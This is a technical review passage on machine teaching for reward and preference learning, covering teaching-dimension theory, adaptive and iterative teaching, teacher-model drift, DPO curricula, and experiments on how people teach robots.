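When the target is a set of reward weights, Mirenzi and Admoni show that a teacher who knows both the weights and the learner's belief can always remove at least one bit of uncertainty. A cut through the belief that passes exactly through the true weights either splits the belief evenly or leaves one side larger. If one side is larger, the teacher can tilt the cut very slightly so that the true weights fall on the smaller side, and the label then removes almost all of the larger side. How much more than one bit the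 teacher can remove depends on the shape of the belief and on whether two real options exist that produce the desired cut. For example, if the cup has only three possible positions, the teacher can't build a pair of table layouts for every cut.

### Keeping secret codes out

A teacher who picks the pairs could use the choice itself as a code. The teacher and learner could number the 40,320 rankings beforehand and agree that each sequence of four different pairs stands for one of the numbers. There are 491,400 such sequences, so four pairs would always be enough, and the learner could ignore the labels. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, describe the extreme version, in which the first example stands for the first target, the second for the second target, and so on. Reward models have no such code, and counting examples under one would be pointless,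 because the number would depend on the code rather than on what the labels reveal about the person.

Goldman and Kearns close the loophole by requiring that the teacher's examples work for every learner whose conclusion fits the labels. Many later theorists found this too strict, because it also stops the teacher from relying on the learner's legitimate habits, such as trying simple explanations first. Most of them have adopted a weaker condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996, under which adding true examples to the teaching set must not lead the learner away from the target. The four-pair code violates this condition, because adding a fifth true pair changes the sequence and sends the learner to a different entry in the codebook.

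Kirkpatrick and colleagues worked out the most efficient kind of teaching that the 1996 condition allows. They call it no-clash teaching because its only rule is that no two targets may each fit the other's teaching set. In one case they describe, four targets that need two examples each under the classical definition need only one each. The saving for the eight meals is smaller than the code suggested. Two rankings that differ only in the order of D and E would clash unless at least one of their teaching sets contained that pair. Each ranking differs from seven others in the order of just one pair, so the teaching sets must contain at least 3.5 pairs on average, and at least one ranking needs four or more.

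In *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017), "preference" refers to the learner's order of preference over hypotheses, not to a person's choice between two answers or two layouts, as readers familiar with RLHF might expect. The teacher and the learner agree on the order in advance, and the learner adopts the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the examples. The teacher therefore has to rule out only the hypotheses that the learner doesn't rank below the target. If the travel assistant always assumes the shortest limit that fits, the teacher needs only one example, the longest journey on which the person takes the train.

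Gao and colleagues prove that a suitable order of this kind lets a teacher convey any half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut, with at most six examples, however many dimensions the space has. A comparison tests which side of a cut the reward weights are on, so the result is relevant to reward learning, but the proof lets the teacher present any point in the space as an example and requires the learner to break ties in exactly the agreed way. For finite classes, Gao and colleagues also show that no order can bring the teaching dimension below the size of the teaching set for the easiest target. Every ranking of eight meals needs seven pairs, so an agreed order cannot reduce the number in that case.

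Theorists are still working out how these measures relate. *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) compares nine of them, including the VC dimension, which determines how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs. Goldman and Kearns showed earlier that the classical teaching dimension can be far larger or far smaller than the VC dimension, so a class that is easy to learn from random examples can be hard to teach.

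### What examples cost on average

The teaching dimension measures the worst case, which can be unrepresentative. Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, instead draw the target at random and study the average number of examples needed. They use the same geometry as the compass example. Each of n available comparisons cuts a d-dimensional space in two, and together the cuts divide it into regions. The n comparisons have the same answers for every target in a region, so the learner has to find the right region.

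In this setting, a region's teaching set consists of its walls. If the teacher leaves out a wall, the learner can't exclude the region on the other side, and once all the walls have labels, every other comparison is redundant. The average number of examples is therefore the average number of walls per region. Ten lines in a plane, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point, make 56 regions with 3.6 walls each on average. A hundred lines make 5,051 regions, and the average rises only to 3.96. It stays below four for any number of lines. In d dimensions, the average grows in proportion to d and stays bounded as comparisons are added.

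A learner without a teacher can go through the comparisons in random order and ask only about those whose answers it can't already infer. It has to ask when a comparison cuts the remaining region, and after k comparisons the chance that the next one does so is at most a constant times d/k. Adding these chances over all n comparisons gives an expected number of questions of order d log n. A learner that gets labels for randomly chosen comparisons needs on the order of n labels.

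In the worst case, all three need on the order of n examples. For instance, if every line is tangent to the same circle, then every line borders the region containing the circle, so even the best teacher has to label all of them. In a simpler case from Goldman and Kearns, a teacher who wants to show that a rule has no exceptions must label every situation in which one could occur.

Kumar and colleagues treat rankings separately in an appendix, where n is the number of items instead of the number of comparisons. They assume that each item has a known position in a space with d dimensions and that the person prefers items closer to some ideal point. For example, meals and the person's ideal meal could be placed on a chart by spiciness and richness. The points equally far from two meals form a line halfway between them, and comparing the meals shows which side of the line the person's ideal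 is on. For a ranking drawn at random from those the items' positions allow, the teacher again needs a number of comparisons of order d on average, compared with an earlier bound of order d log n for a learner.

The table applies their counting formulas to small cases. The learner's column gives the logarithm of the number of rankings, which is a lower bound on the average number of questions a learner must ask. The figures for random pairs are approximate.

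| Items to rank | Possible rankings | Teacher | Learner, at least | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, in any order | 40,320 | 7 | 15.3 | 25 |
| 8, placed on a two-trait chart | 351 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 22 of 28 |
| 100, in any order | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 99 | 525 | 4,900 |
| 100, placed on a two-trait chart | 12.1 million | 4.0 | 23.5 | 3,900 of 4,950 |

With 100 items, the chart cuts the teacher's average from 99 comparisons to four and the learner's minimum from 525 to about 24, while random selection still needs most of the pairs. So when there are many items and the structure is simple, a learner that chooses its own comparisons can get most of the saving over random selection. The teacher needs about a sixth as many comparisons as the learner here, and that factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

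### Teaching a reward function

A teacher may know that a small teaching set exists without knowing which examples are in it. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one is equivalent to the classic set cover problem. Each example rules out certain wrong targets, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. No known fast method always finds the smallest cover. The usual remedy is to repeatedly pick the example that rules out the most remaining wrong targets. This greedy rule gets reasonably close to the minimum.

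*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) applies this idea to robots that infer a reward function from demonstrations. A demonstration shows the robot what the teacher does in a series of situations. The teacher's action must lead to at least as much reward as every available alternative, so each action implies several comparisons, and therefore several cuts through the space of weights. Many sets of weights produce the same best behaviour, so Brown and Niekum don't try to teach the exact weights. Their algorithm works out all the cuts implied by the best behaviour, then greedily picks demonstrations until it has covered them.

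In the smallest example, a robot crosses a grid of six white and grey cells. The true weights penalise both colours, but grey much more than white. One demonstration shows a path that needs no detour to avoid grey, so the robot learns that grey is no better than white but can't rule out that they are equally bad. If the demonstration instead starts in the top right corner, where the best path makes a detour around the grey cell, the robot can learn everything from it that it could learn from the full behaviour.

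An earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes picked demonstrations by how much they shrank the volume of possible weights, but Brown and Niekum found that it often stopped too soon. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions, the weights must lie exactly on the boundary between preferring one and preferring the other. That boundary has no volume, so the method calculates that no uncertainty remains, even though the boundary can still contain very different reward functions. Counting uncovered cuts instead of measuring volume avoids this mistake.

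Brown and Niekum also propose using the size of the teaching set as a lower bound on the number of queries a learner would need. This follows from the two-line argument above if the set is the smallest possible. A set chosen greedily can be somewhat larger than the minimum, so in practice its size is an estimate of the bound.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the approach to comparisons, corrections of the robot's path and emergency stops. In a small grid world, they gave the robot five randomly sampled pieces of one kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights, because each demonstration implies many cuts, while a comparison implies only one. Comparisons matched demonstrations at around 15 to 20 pieces.

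With unlimited feedback, the order reverses. Larian and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate cases, all possible comparisons together leave a smaller region than all possible demonstrations. A comparison can show directly which of two bad paths is worse, while demonstrations show only that the best path beats the others and can leave that question open.

Their other theorem shows that even unlimited feedback can leave the reward undetermined if all of it comes from one environment. Suppose the table-laying robot learns in a room where every layout leaves the diner the same small amount of space. The labels in that room are the same whatever weight the person puts on space. The robot may then choose badly in a larger room, and further lessons in the old room won't help. The proof generalises this by adding to the true weights a component that no comparison in the first environment can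 detect, then finding a comparison in the second environment that the altered weights get wrong.

A teacher therefore has to choose environments as well as examples. Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments greedily, by how many new cuts each makes available, then picks feedback within them the same way. They tested it on two families of simulated grid worlds, one of which contained lava, with 50 layouts in each family and ten held out for testing. They compared it with drawing the same amount of feedback at random across environments, and repeated the experiment ten times.

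The chosen feedback led to no loss of reward on the held-out layouts of the plain grid world and almost none in the lava world, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. Random feedback led to clear losses. In the lava world, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops because two randomly drawn paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. The algorithm covered every available cut, as it is designed to do, while random feedback covered only a small fraction. The algorithm's success did not come from using more environments, since with comparisons alone it used 6.3 plain layouts on average, compared with 7.2 for random feedback.

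These results show that well-chosen examples beat random ones when the teacher knows the true weights. The experiment included no learner-chosen queries, so it doesn't measure how much of this advantage a learner could have obtained by choosing for itself.

### Wrong labels and unsuitable targets

The small numbers in this section hold only if every label is right. With the error rate of 16% suggested by the InstructGPT contractors' disagreements, all seven labels in the ranking example would be right only about 30% of the time. The learner also couldn't detect an error, because a minimal teaching set has no redundant labels to check against. The seven pairs form a chain, and any combination of labels on a chain fits some ranking. With all 28 pairs, a false label can show up as a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

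Having several people label each pair restores some protection against labeling errors. If nine people label each of the seven adjacent pairs, with independent errors, and the majority decides, all seven final labels are correct about 95% of the time. That takes 63 labels, more than twice the number of available pairs.

The difficulty is greater under the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors are most common when two options have similar scores. If neighbouring meals differ by one point, people label each adjacent pair correctly 73% of the time, but get all seven right only 11% of the time. They would label A against H correctly 99.9% of the time, but that pair adds nothing once the teacher has given the adjacent ones. The most useful pairs in the noiseless theory are therefore the hardest for people to label. A teacher who already knows the ranking doesn't have to judge these pairs afresh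 and may avoid most of the errors. However, people often have no such ranking in mind, and the theory assumes that the teacher knows the target.

A reward model can also learn less from a correct label than the theory assumes. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry formula reweights reward functions but never discards any, so strictly speaking it has no teaching set. The definition of a teaching set has to be relaxed to something like Brown and Niekum's, which accepts any learned reward whose resulting behaviour loses no more than a set amount. The number of examples needed then depends on that tolerance and on how noisy the learner assumes the labels are. A teacher who tailors each successive example to the learner's belief must also know that belief.

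The last assumption is that the learner can represent the person's true ranking. With the two-trait chart, a teacher needs an average of 3.5 comparisons for eight meals instead of seven, because the chart allows only 351 of the 40,320 possible rankings. If the person's taste also depends on a third trait, such as price, the true ranking may not be among the 351. The learner will still fill in the 24 or so unlabelled pairs as if the chart were right, and a few truthful examples may not reveal the problem. Labelling some of those pairs would test the chart, but a teacher who aims for the smallest possible set leaves them out as redundant.

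## Teachers who adapt to what the learner already knows

A teacher who knows a person's ranking of eight meals can write out the seven adjacent pairs before teaching begins. Adapting each example to the learner's progress takes extra work. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for the standard learners in teaching theory, adapting does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case.

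They compared two teachers who both know the target and the learner's first guess. One sees the learner's new guess after every example, while the other must plan the whole lesson in advance. The learner keeps a version space and always holds one guess from it. If its next guess doesn't depend on its current one, both teachers need the same number of examples in the worst case. In the meals example, the learner may adopt a wrong ranking as long as any adjacent pair is missing, whatever ranking it holds now. A teacher who sees the guesses can stop early if the learner happens to guess the target, but this doesn't lower the worst-case number. The result also covers learners that follow a fixed order of preference over hypotheses, like those of Gao and colleagues.

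### When watching the learner helps

Adapting can help when the learner revises its current guess instead of starting over. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the target is one or two rectangles on a grid, and the teacher reveals whether a cell is inside or outside the target, one cell at a time. The learner tends to keep the same number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible.

A simplified case shows why a teacher who can observe the learner needs fewer examples. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that a row of 15 cells is inside. The teacher marks the middle cell as outside, and the learner keeps either the seven cells on its left or the seven on its right. A teacher who sees which piece the learner kept marks the middle of that piece and repeats, leaving three cells, then one, then none. That takes four examples. A teacher who can't see the learner has to mark all 15 cells,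 because the learner could still believe that any unmarked cell is inside. For the full problem, Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio of the second teacher's number of examples to the first's grows at least in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of cells inside the learner's first guess.

Adapting to the learner helps only if the learner's next guess depends on its current one and there are ties, meaning choices that the teacher can't predict. Without ties, the teacher could simulate the learner and write the same lesson in advance.

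People revise in small steps. Chen and colleagues asked 215 online participants to draw rectangles that fitted some revealed cells, then changed the cells. Of those who had needed two rectangles, 89% kept two even when one would have been enough after the change. The interface let people drag the edges of their old rectangles, which may have encouraged small changes.

In a second trial, 200 people learned targets from an adaptive teacher, from random cells, or from a greedy teacher who always ruled out as many rectangles as possible. The adaptive teacher needed the fewest examples and random cells the most. Most of the adaptive teacher's advantage over the greedy one came when people had to go from two rectangles to one. When the target had two rectangles, the greedy teacher did nearly as well, because at most 12 cells are enough to determine both. The trial didn't include a lesson planned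 in advance for learners who revise in small steps, so it can't separate the value of watching people from that of knowing how they revise.

### Teaching a learner that takes gradient steps

Training a reward model is also a series of small revisions. Each step moves the weights w a short way from their current values, by subtracting the gradient g of the error on the latest example, multiplied by a step size η. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, asked which example a teacher should supply at each step if the teacher knows both the current weights and the target weights w*. After one step, the squared distance to the target is

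‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

The first term is the old distance, which the teacher can't change. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example, because it is large when the learner's prediction is badly wrong. They call ⟨w − w*, g⟩ its usefulness, because it is large when the step points towards the target. Their greedy rule picks the example that minimises

η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

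Suppose the table-laying robot gives nearness and space a weight of one each, while the true weights are three and one. The squared distance between the robot's weights and the true weights is four. The robot learns by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the teacher has three pairs to choose from.

| Preferred layout | Difficulty | Usefulness | Squared distance after a step of size 1 | After a step of size 4 |
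|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup one step nearer, same space | 0.07 | 0.54 | 3.00 | 0.85 |
| One step more space, cup equally near | 0.07 | 0 | 4.07 | 5.16 |
| Cup one step nearer, one step less space | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

With a step of size 1, the greedy teacher picks the third pair, which tests the cup against space. With a step of size 4, that pair corrects the weight on nearness but changes the weight on space from 1 to −1, so the first pair is better. The second pair makes the robot worse in both cases, even though its label is true, because the label increases the weight on space, which was already right.

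Difficulty matters most when steps are large, as they tend to be early in training. Liu and colleagues therefore expect a good teacher to start with easy examples and move on to hard ones. Their teacher followed this order when it taught a classifier to tell handwritten digits apart.

They prove two guarantees. The greedy teacher is never slower than random selection if being closer to the target always means having less teaching left to do after the next example. The stronger guarantee, an exponential speed-up, requires a teacher who can construct examples. Such a teacher builds an example whose features lie exactly along the learner's remaining error, x = γ(w − w*). The learner then moves straight towards the target without overshooting, provided that

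0 < γ × slope of the error ≤ 1/η

where the slope says how fast the error changes with the learner's prediction. If the product in the middle stays above some positive minimum, every step removes at least a fixed share of the distance. The number of examples needed to get within a distance ε then grows only with log(1/ε). If each example halves the distance, for instance, ten examples bring it below a thousandth of its original size.

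The error function behind the Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but the theorem lets the teacher choose the label as well as the example, which is a problem for preference learning. If the robot's weights point in the right direction but are twice as large as they should be, a true label on a pair that lies along the error makes them even larger, and only a label that contradicts the target shrinks them.

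A teacher may also be limited to a pool of existing examples. The exponential speed-up still holds if the teacher can rescale the examples and the pool covers every direction the error might take. A teacher can't rescale a pair of chatbot answers, but most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues used an ordinary pool without rescaling. The greedy teacher still taught linear models much faster than random selection did. It also did better than showing the same selected examples in random order, so the order mattered as well as the selection.

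This teacher responds to the learner's state at every step but doesn't need to observe it. Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient learner is deterministic, so a teacher that knows the starting weights can calculate every later state and choose the whole sequence of examples in advance.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's weights has to observe the learner. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies such a teacher, who also represents examples differently from the learner and uses exams to infer the weights. If the learner answers with a numerical score, the teacher can work out d weights exactly from d suitably chosen questions. In the simplest case, one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can then calculate how the weights change. Otherwise, the teacher has to repeat the exam in every round. If the learner answers only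 yes or no, the teacher can only estimate the weights, and picks the exam questions by active learning. For a reward model that works with 4,096 dimensions, an exact exam would require 4,096 questions, but these would take only computing time, since the model itself answers them.

### Teacher-model drift

A human teacher can't run thousands of exam questions and usually relies on memory of past lessons. That memory goes out of date if someone else has taught the learner in the meantime. Mirenzi and Admoni call the resulting gap teacher-model drift and measure it in bits:

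drift = log₂(size of the region the teacher thinks is left / size of the region actually left)

The definition assumes noiseless labels, each of which removes part of the region for good. Under that assumption, drift changes by an exact amount with each event:

- A pair that the teacher doesn't see adds the bits it removes from the learner's belief.
- A pair from the teacher adds the bits it removes from the learner's belief and subtracts the bits it removes from the teacher's model.
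- A true statement by the learner about its own belief subtracts the bits it removes from the teacher's model.

In the compass example, suppose that Anna and Ben take turns to teach the robot, and neither sees the other's lessons.

| Event | Range left for the robot | Range in Anna's model | Anna's drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna teaches that a nearer cup is better | 180° | 180° | 0 bits |
| Ben teaches that more space is better | 90° | 180° | 1 bit |
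| Ben teaches that nearness outweighs space | 45° | 180° | 2 bits |
| The robot shows Anna that it already prefers more space | 45° | 90° | 1 bit |
| Anna teaches that nearness outweighs space | 45° | 45° | 0 bits |

Anna's last lesson should remove one bit according to her model, but it teaches the robot nothing because the robot had already learned it from Ben. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that a pair that seems to remove b bits removes at least b minus the drift, and Anna's lesson is the worst case. The bound is not very informative when drift is large, since it then allows for the loss of all b bits even if most pairs still teach the robot something. A teacher's own pair can also increase drift if it removes a larger share of the learner's belief than of the teacher's model.

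Mirenzi and Admoni call the robot's message to Anna an understanding statement. Like a lesson, it is a pair of layouts with the preferred one marked, but it shows the teacher what the robot already believes. They tested two ways of choosing it. A mean statement gives the centre of the robot's belief. A ToM-2 statement, named after second-order theory of mind, is the true statement that rules out the most in the robot's reconstruction of the teacher's model. After Ben's lessons, the statement about space rules out half of Anna's 180 degrees, or one bit. A mean statement would point to the middle of the robot's 45 degrees and rule out only headings more than 90 degrees away from it. Those make up 22.5 of Anna's 180 degrees, so it would give 0.19 bits.

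Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with 10 to 30 reward weights and 50 trials. The table gives the number of rounds until the learner's alignment with the true reward reached 0.8.

| Who picks the pairs | Rounds per weight | Rounds for 30 weights |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | about 1.6 | 48 |
| Teachers with perfect knowledge of the learner | about 0.8 | 24 |
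| Teachers with stale models | about 1.1 | 33 |
| Teachers with models corrected by ToM-2 statements | about 0.95 | 28 or 29 |

Even the teachers with outdated models of the learner did better than the learner's own questions, which drift doesn't affect but which gain at most one bit each on average. With 30 weights, drift reduced the number of rounds the teachers saved from 24 to 15, and ToM-2 statements recovered about half of that loss. Mean statements helped with ten weights, but with 20 or more they did no better than making no statements, and sometimes did worse.

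These counts do not include the statements. With one statement at the start of each two-round turn, the corrected teachers would have read about 14 statements over 28 rounds. If reading a statement took as long as building a lesson, the total of 42 or 43 would exceed the 33 rounds that teachers needed without statements. Reading is presumably quicker, but the time saved depends on how much quicker. The simulation also favored teachers by letting them make any cut they wanted. The simulated learner reweighted its belief instead of cutting it, so the bit counts were no longer exact, and Mirenzi and Admoni measured the distance between the two beliefs differently in the simulation.

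They then tested the statements on 101 people recruited online. Each participant taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed them the correct arrangement. Participants built each pair by dragging the objects into a better and a worse layout. In each block of 16 rounds, they alternated every two rounds with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In the blocks with statements, each of the participant's rounds began with a statement, which they had to put into their own words before continuing.

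The robot ended up closer to the true reward with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or mean statements. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences, respectively. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would get a better result with ToM-2 statements than with none, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Final alignment also reflects the co-teacher's work, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much each participant's own rounds reduced the reward the robot would lose by acting on its belief. On that measure, ToM-2 statements still did better than no statements (an effect of 0.24), but their advantage over mean statements was 0.07 and could easily be due to chance. The case for modelling the teacher, rather than just reporting what the robot believes, is therefore weaker for people than in simulation.

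Participants also completed two blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them. The finding that a teacher needs half as many rounds as a learner choosing its own queries therefore comes only from the simulation, where teachers make no mistakes.

### Learners that ask questions or have their own preferences

A teacher can adapt even when the learner picks every question, because the answers influence what the learner asks next. Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, studied a system that searches for a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A literal teacher judges each word on its own, while a planning teacher considers how the answer will affect later questions. The planning teacher may say yes to a barely relevant word because the system will then look at that word's neighbours,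 which include the target.

In simulations with 100 candidate words and 30 questions, the system found relevant words faster when the teacher planned answers to steer it than when the teacher answered literally. It improved further when its model of the teacher accounted for this planning. With two options, for example, such a system can identify the better one from a single answer, whereas a system that interprets answers literally has to try both several times.

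Assuming a planning teacher is risky, however, because performance fell sharply when the system interpreted literal answers as planned ones. Peltola and colleagues avoided this problem with a system that considers both kinds of teacher and learns which one it has. Ten students and researchers played the game with 20 target words each. They did better with this system than with one that treated their answers as literal, and the difference was clear after 12 questions. This small study suggests that some people answer with the next question in mind. In preference learning, a reward model would treat such an answer as a plain statement of what the person likes.

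Planned answers can be false, which may cause problems if anyone later reuses the labels to train another model. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021), the teacher instead helps a learner that asks questions by adding explanatory examples, so the help doesn't depend on false answers.

A teacher can also adapt to what the learner won't do. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) used a grid where stars are worth 1.0 and pluses 0.9. The teacher demonstrates a route, and the learner copies it as closely as its own aversions allow. One learner avoided certain cells near the stars. It earned only 0.01 on average from a teacher who ignored this and kept demonstrating the route to a star. It earned 7.20 from a teacher who took the aversion into account and could demonstrate the route to a plus instead. A learner without aversions earned about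 8.0 from either teacher.

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's aversions can discover them by watching the learner. In a related experiment with strict limits on what the learner would do, the teacher showed a route, watched what the learner did with it, and adjusted the next demonstration. After three rounds, the better of two such methods brought the learner to 7.50, compared with 7.62 from a teacher who knew the limits and 3.94 from one who ignored them. A teacher who assumed every possible aversion as a precaution brought the learner to only 1.68.

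These learners copied demonstrations, but an RLHF policy faces a similar trade-off when the β penalty keeps it close to its reference policy. The policy may learn less from an ideal answer it can hardly produce than from a slightly worse one it can produce more easily. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat the learner's aversions as fixed, so their teacher finds the best behaviour those aversions allow.

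### Curricula in current training

Developers who train language models on preference pairs have mostly used a simpler kind of adaptation, a curriculum that orders examples from easy to hard. These methods differ in what they measure about the learner, and some measure nothing. Curri-DPO, published in 2024, introduced the approach for DPO. As *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes it, Curri-DPO starts with four answers to each prompt, which an outside judge ranks from best to worst. The best and worst answers make an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium one, and the best and second-best a hard one. Training goes through the three levels in turn, and after each stage the current policy becomes the new reference policy. The difficulty of a pair depends only on the judge's ranking, so every model gets the same curriculum.

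Kumar and colleagues do measure the learner, but only once, before training. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a small language model converts that answer and the two in the preference pair into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. The score is

similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.3 to the unsafe one, the pair scores 0.5 and counts as easy. With the similarities reversed, it scores −0.5 and counts as hard. Kumar and colleagues rank all the pairs by score and split the ranking into three stages. Within each stage, the share of pairs in use grows with the square root of training time. If that share starts near zero, half of the pairs are in use after a quarter of the steps.

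They tested the method on three models with eight or nine billion parameters whose built-in safety training had been removed. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful answers, averaged over the three models and three safety benchmarks that differed from the training data.

| Training method | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard, one stage | 19.3% |
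| Curri-DPO's stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% |
| Stages and growing pool together | 9.9% |

The Curri-DPO row uses that method's stages with the new difficulty score, so it doesn't test the original method. The growing pool accounts for most of the improvement, but it also makes the model see easy pairs more often, because they enter earlier. None of the five runs combines stages and a growing pool with a random order of difficulty, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from fitting the order to the model. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this approach is a teacher who knows the learner's starting point and then plans the whole lesson.

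*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the safety study lacks, though its model learned from a simulator's rewards and not from preference pairs. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, works as a courier in a simulated city, choosing orders and routes over a whole shift. After every 200 training runs, the system tests it on fixed exercises in three skills: obeying traffic rules, getting around obstacles and planning several orders at once. The system tracks the model's state as a running average of its failure rate in each skill. It divides 70% of the next training tasks among the skills according to these averages and draws the rest from the ordinary mix.

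Kang and colleagues compared this adaptive curriculum with three alternatives over 100 updates. One drew all tasks from the ordinary mix. Another kept the same 70% share of targeted tasks but never updated the failure rates measured at the start, and a third chose its targets at random. The adaptive curriculum led to 18% more income than the ordinary mix, 10% more than the fixed targets and 14% more than the random ones. These figures imply that the fixed targets beat the ordinary mix by about 7% and the random ones beat it by about 4%. Most of the gain therefore came from updating the targets as the model learned.

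That fits the theory, because the effect of reinforcement learning on each skill is hard to predict and a plan made at the start goes out of date. But the evidence comes from one small model in one simulated job. The comparison also gives each method the same number of training runs without counting the turns used by the exercises. Each check takes at most 960 turns (three skills, 16 exercises per skill, up to 20 turns per exercise), while 200 training runs take up to 12,000, so measuring the learner adds roughly 8% if all of them run to full length.

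## How well people teach in practice

The small numbers of examples in teaching theory depend on a teacher who knows the target and picks the best examples for conveying it. People may not do either well. They can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to say why, which is one of the reasons for collecting comparisons. Someone who can't put a preference into words will also struggle to build a pair of answers that isolates it.

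Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* when they asked people to write down which email addresses a program should accept as valid. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4, which had to predict each participant's decisions, did slightly worse with these written rules than with no information about the person, although the difference may be noise.

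However, a teacher may not need to know the whole rule. Someone who can't define a good chatbot answer may still remember an excellent one and a terrible one. If the learner can make good use of typical and extreme examples, it matters less that the teacher knows the rule imperfectly.

### Starting from the extremes

People do seem to choose such cases first. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to lay photos of everyday objects along a ruler, according to how easily a person could pick up each object with one hand. The participants wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each photo, then taught the difference to a humanoid robot by holding up as few photos as they thought necessary.

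Two photos, one from each side of the border between the two labels, would have been enough to teach the labels. Nobody started near the border. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else, and they showed about eight photos on average. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. They had just sorted and labelled all the photos themselves, so not knowing where the border was can't explain why they avoided it.

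Khan and colleagues suggest that this can be a sensible way to teach a learner that doesn't know which features matter. Suppose each object has a position between 0 and 1 on the feature that matters, with the border at 0.5, and the learner also considers irrelevant features such as colour. After seeing one object from each side, it picks at random among the rules that fit both. A rule about an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, while a rule about the right feature usually does better, even if its border is somewhat off. Two examples that lie far apart leave more rules about the right feature in play, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them. The best position for the graspable example is

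a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

and the best position for the other is 1 − a. Here c measures how many rules about irrelevant features still fit. With no irrelevant features, c is zero and both examples belong at the border. With ten features, nine of them irrelevant, c is about 3 after two examples, and the best positions are 0.94 and 0.06. As examples accumulate, fewer irrelevant features fit by coincidence, and by the fourth pair of examples the best positions are about 0.61 and 0.39.

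A reward model with thousands of features is closer to the second case than the first, so obvious comparisons may be less wasteful early in training than the noiseless theory implies. People also label obvious comparisons most reliably. But the robot in this experiment only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, so the experiment is evidence of how people teach, but not of how much a learner gains from it.

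### The step people lost track of

Rules with several conditions are harder to teach. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) used conjunctions, which are rules that hold only if all their conditions do. Participants taught a robot called Simon to recognise a "house", meaning a pink triangle on top of a square. Each figure had six features (the colour, shape and size of its top and bottom pieces), three of which determined whether it was a house.

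In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) worked out how many examples such rules need when there are six yes-or-no features.

| Who picks the examples | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 96, for a 95% chance of at most 10% error |
| The learner | between 10 and 64 |
| The learner, after seeing one positive example | 6 more |
| The best possible teacher | at most 7 |

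The figure of 96 exceeds the 64 possible objects because random draws can repeat and the guarantee covers every way of drawing them. The learner's range is so wide because some rules fit only one of the 64 objects, and the learner may have to try nearly all 64 to find it. Once the learner has a positive example, it can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still fits the rule.

The best teacher needs only five examples to teach "house". After the learner sees the first house, each of the six features may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules.

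| Example | Possible rules left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| A house | 64 | |
| Another house, with all three irrelevant features changed | 8 | 3 |
| Not a house: only the colour of the top is wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Not a house: only the shape of the top is wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Not a house: only the shape of the bottom is wrong | 1 | 1 |

The teacher's advantage comes entirely from the second house. As with meals G and H in the ranking example, a learner wouldn't ask about this house, because it would expect only a one-in-eight chance of getting the answer that removes three bits. If the answer were no, the learner couldn't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

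In the first trial, 24 people taught Simon without any advice. Twenty-two of them started with a house, but only two ever changed all three irrelevant features at once. About a third of the figures they showed as non-houses were as informative as possible. Only six people taught the exact rule, and they needed 10.7 examples on average.

In a second trial, 20 people taught a simulated Simon one rule without advice and then another after a prompt. Ten were asked only to use as few examples as possible, and most of them stopped too early. The other ten were given the best teacher's strategy in plain words. Seven of them changed all the irrelevant features together, but only three conveyed the exact rule, and only one did it in five examples. They understood that a negative example should differ from a positive one in a single feature, but they tended to try several wrong values for the same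 feature instead of moving on to the next.

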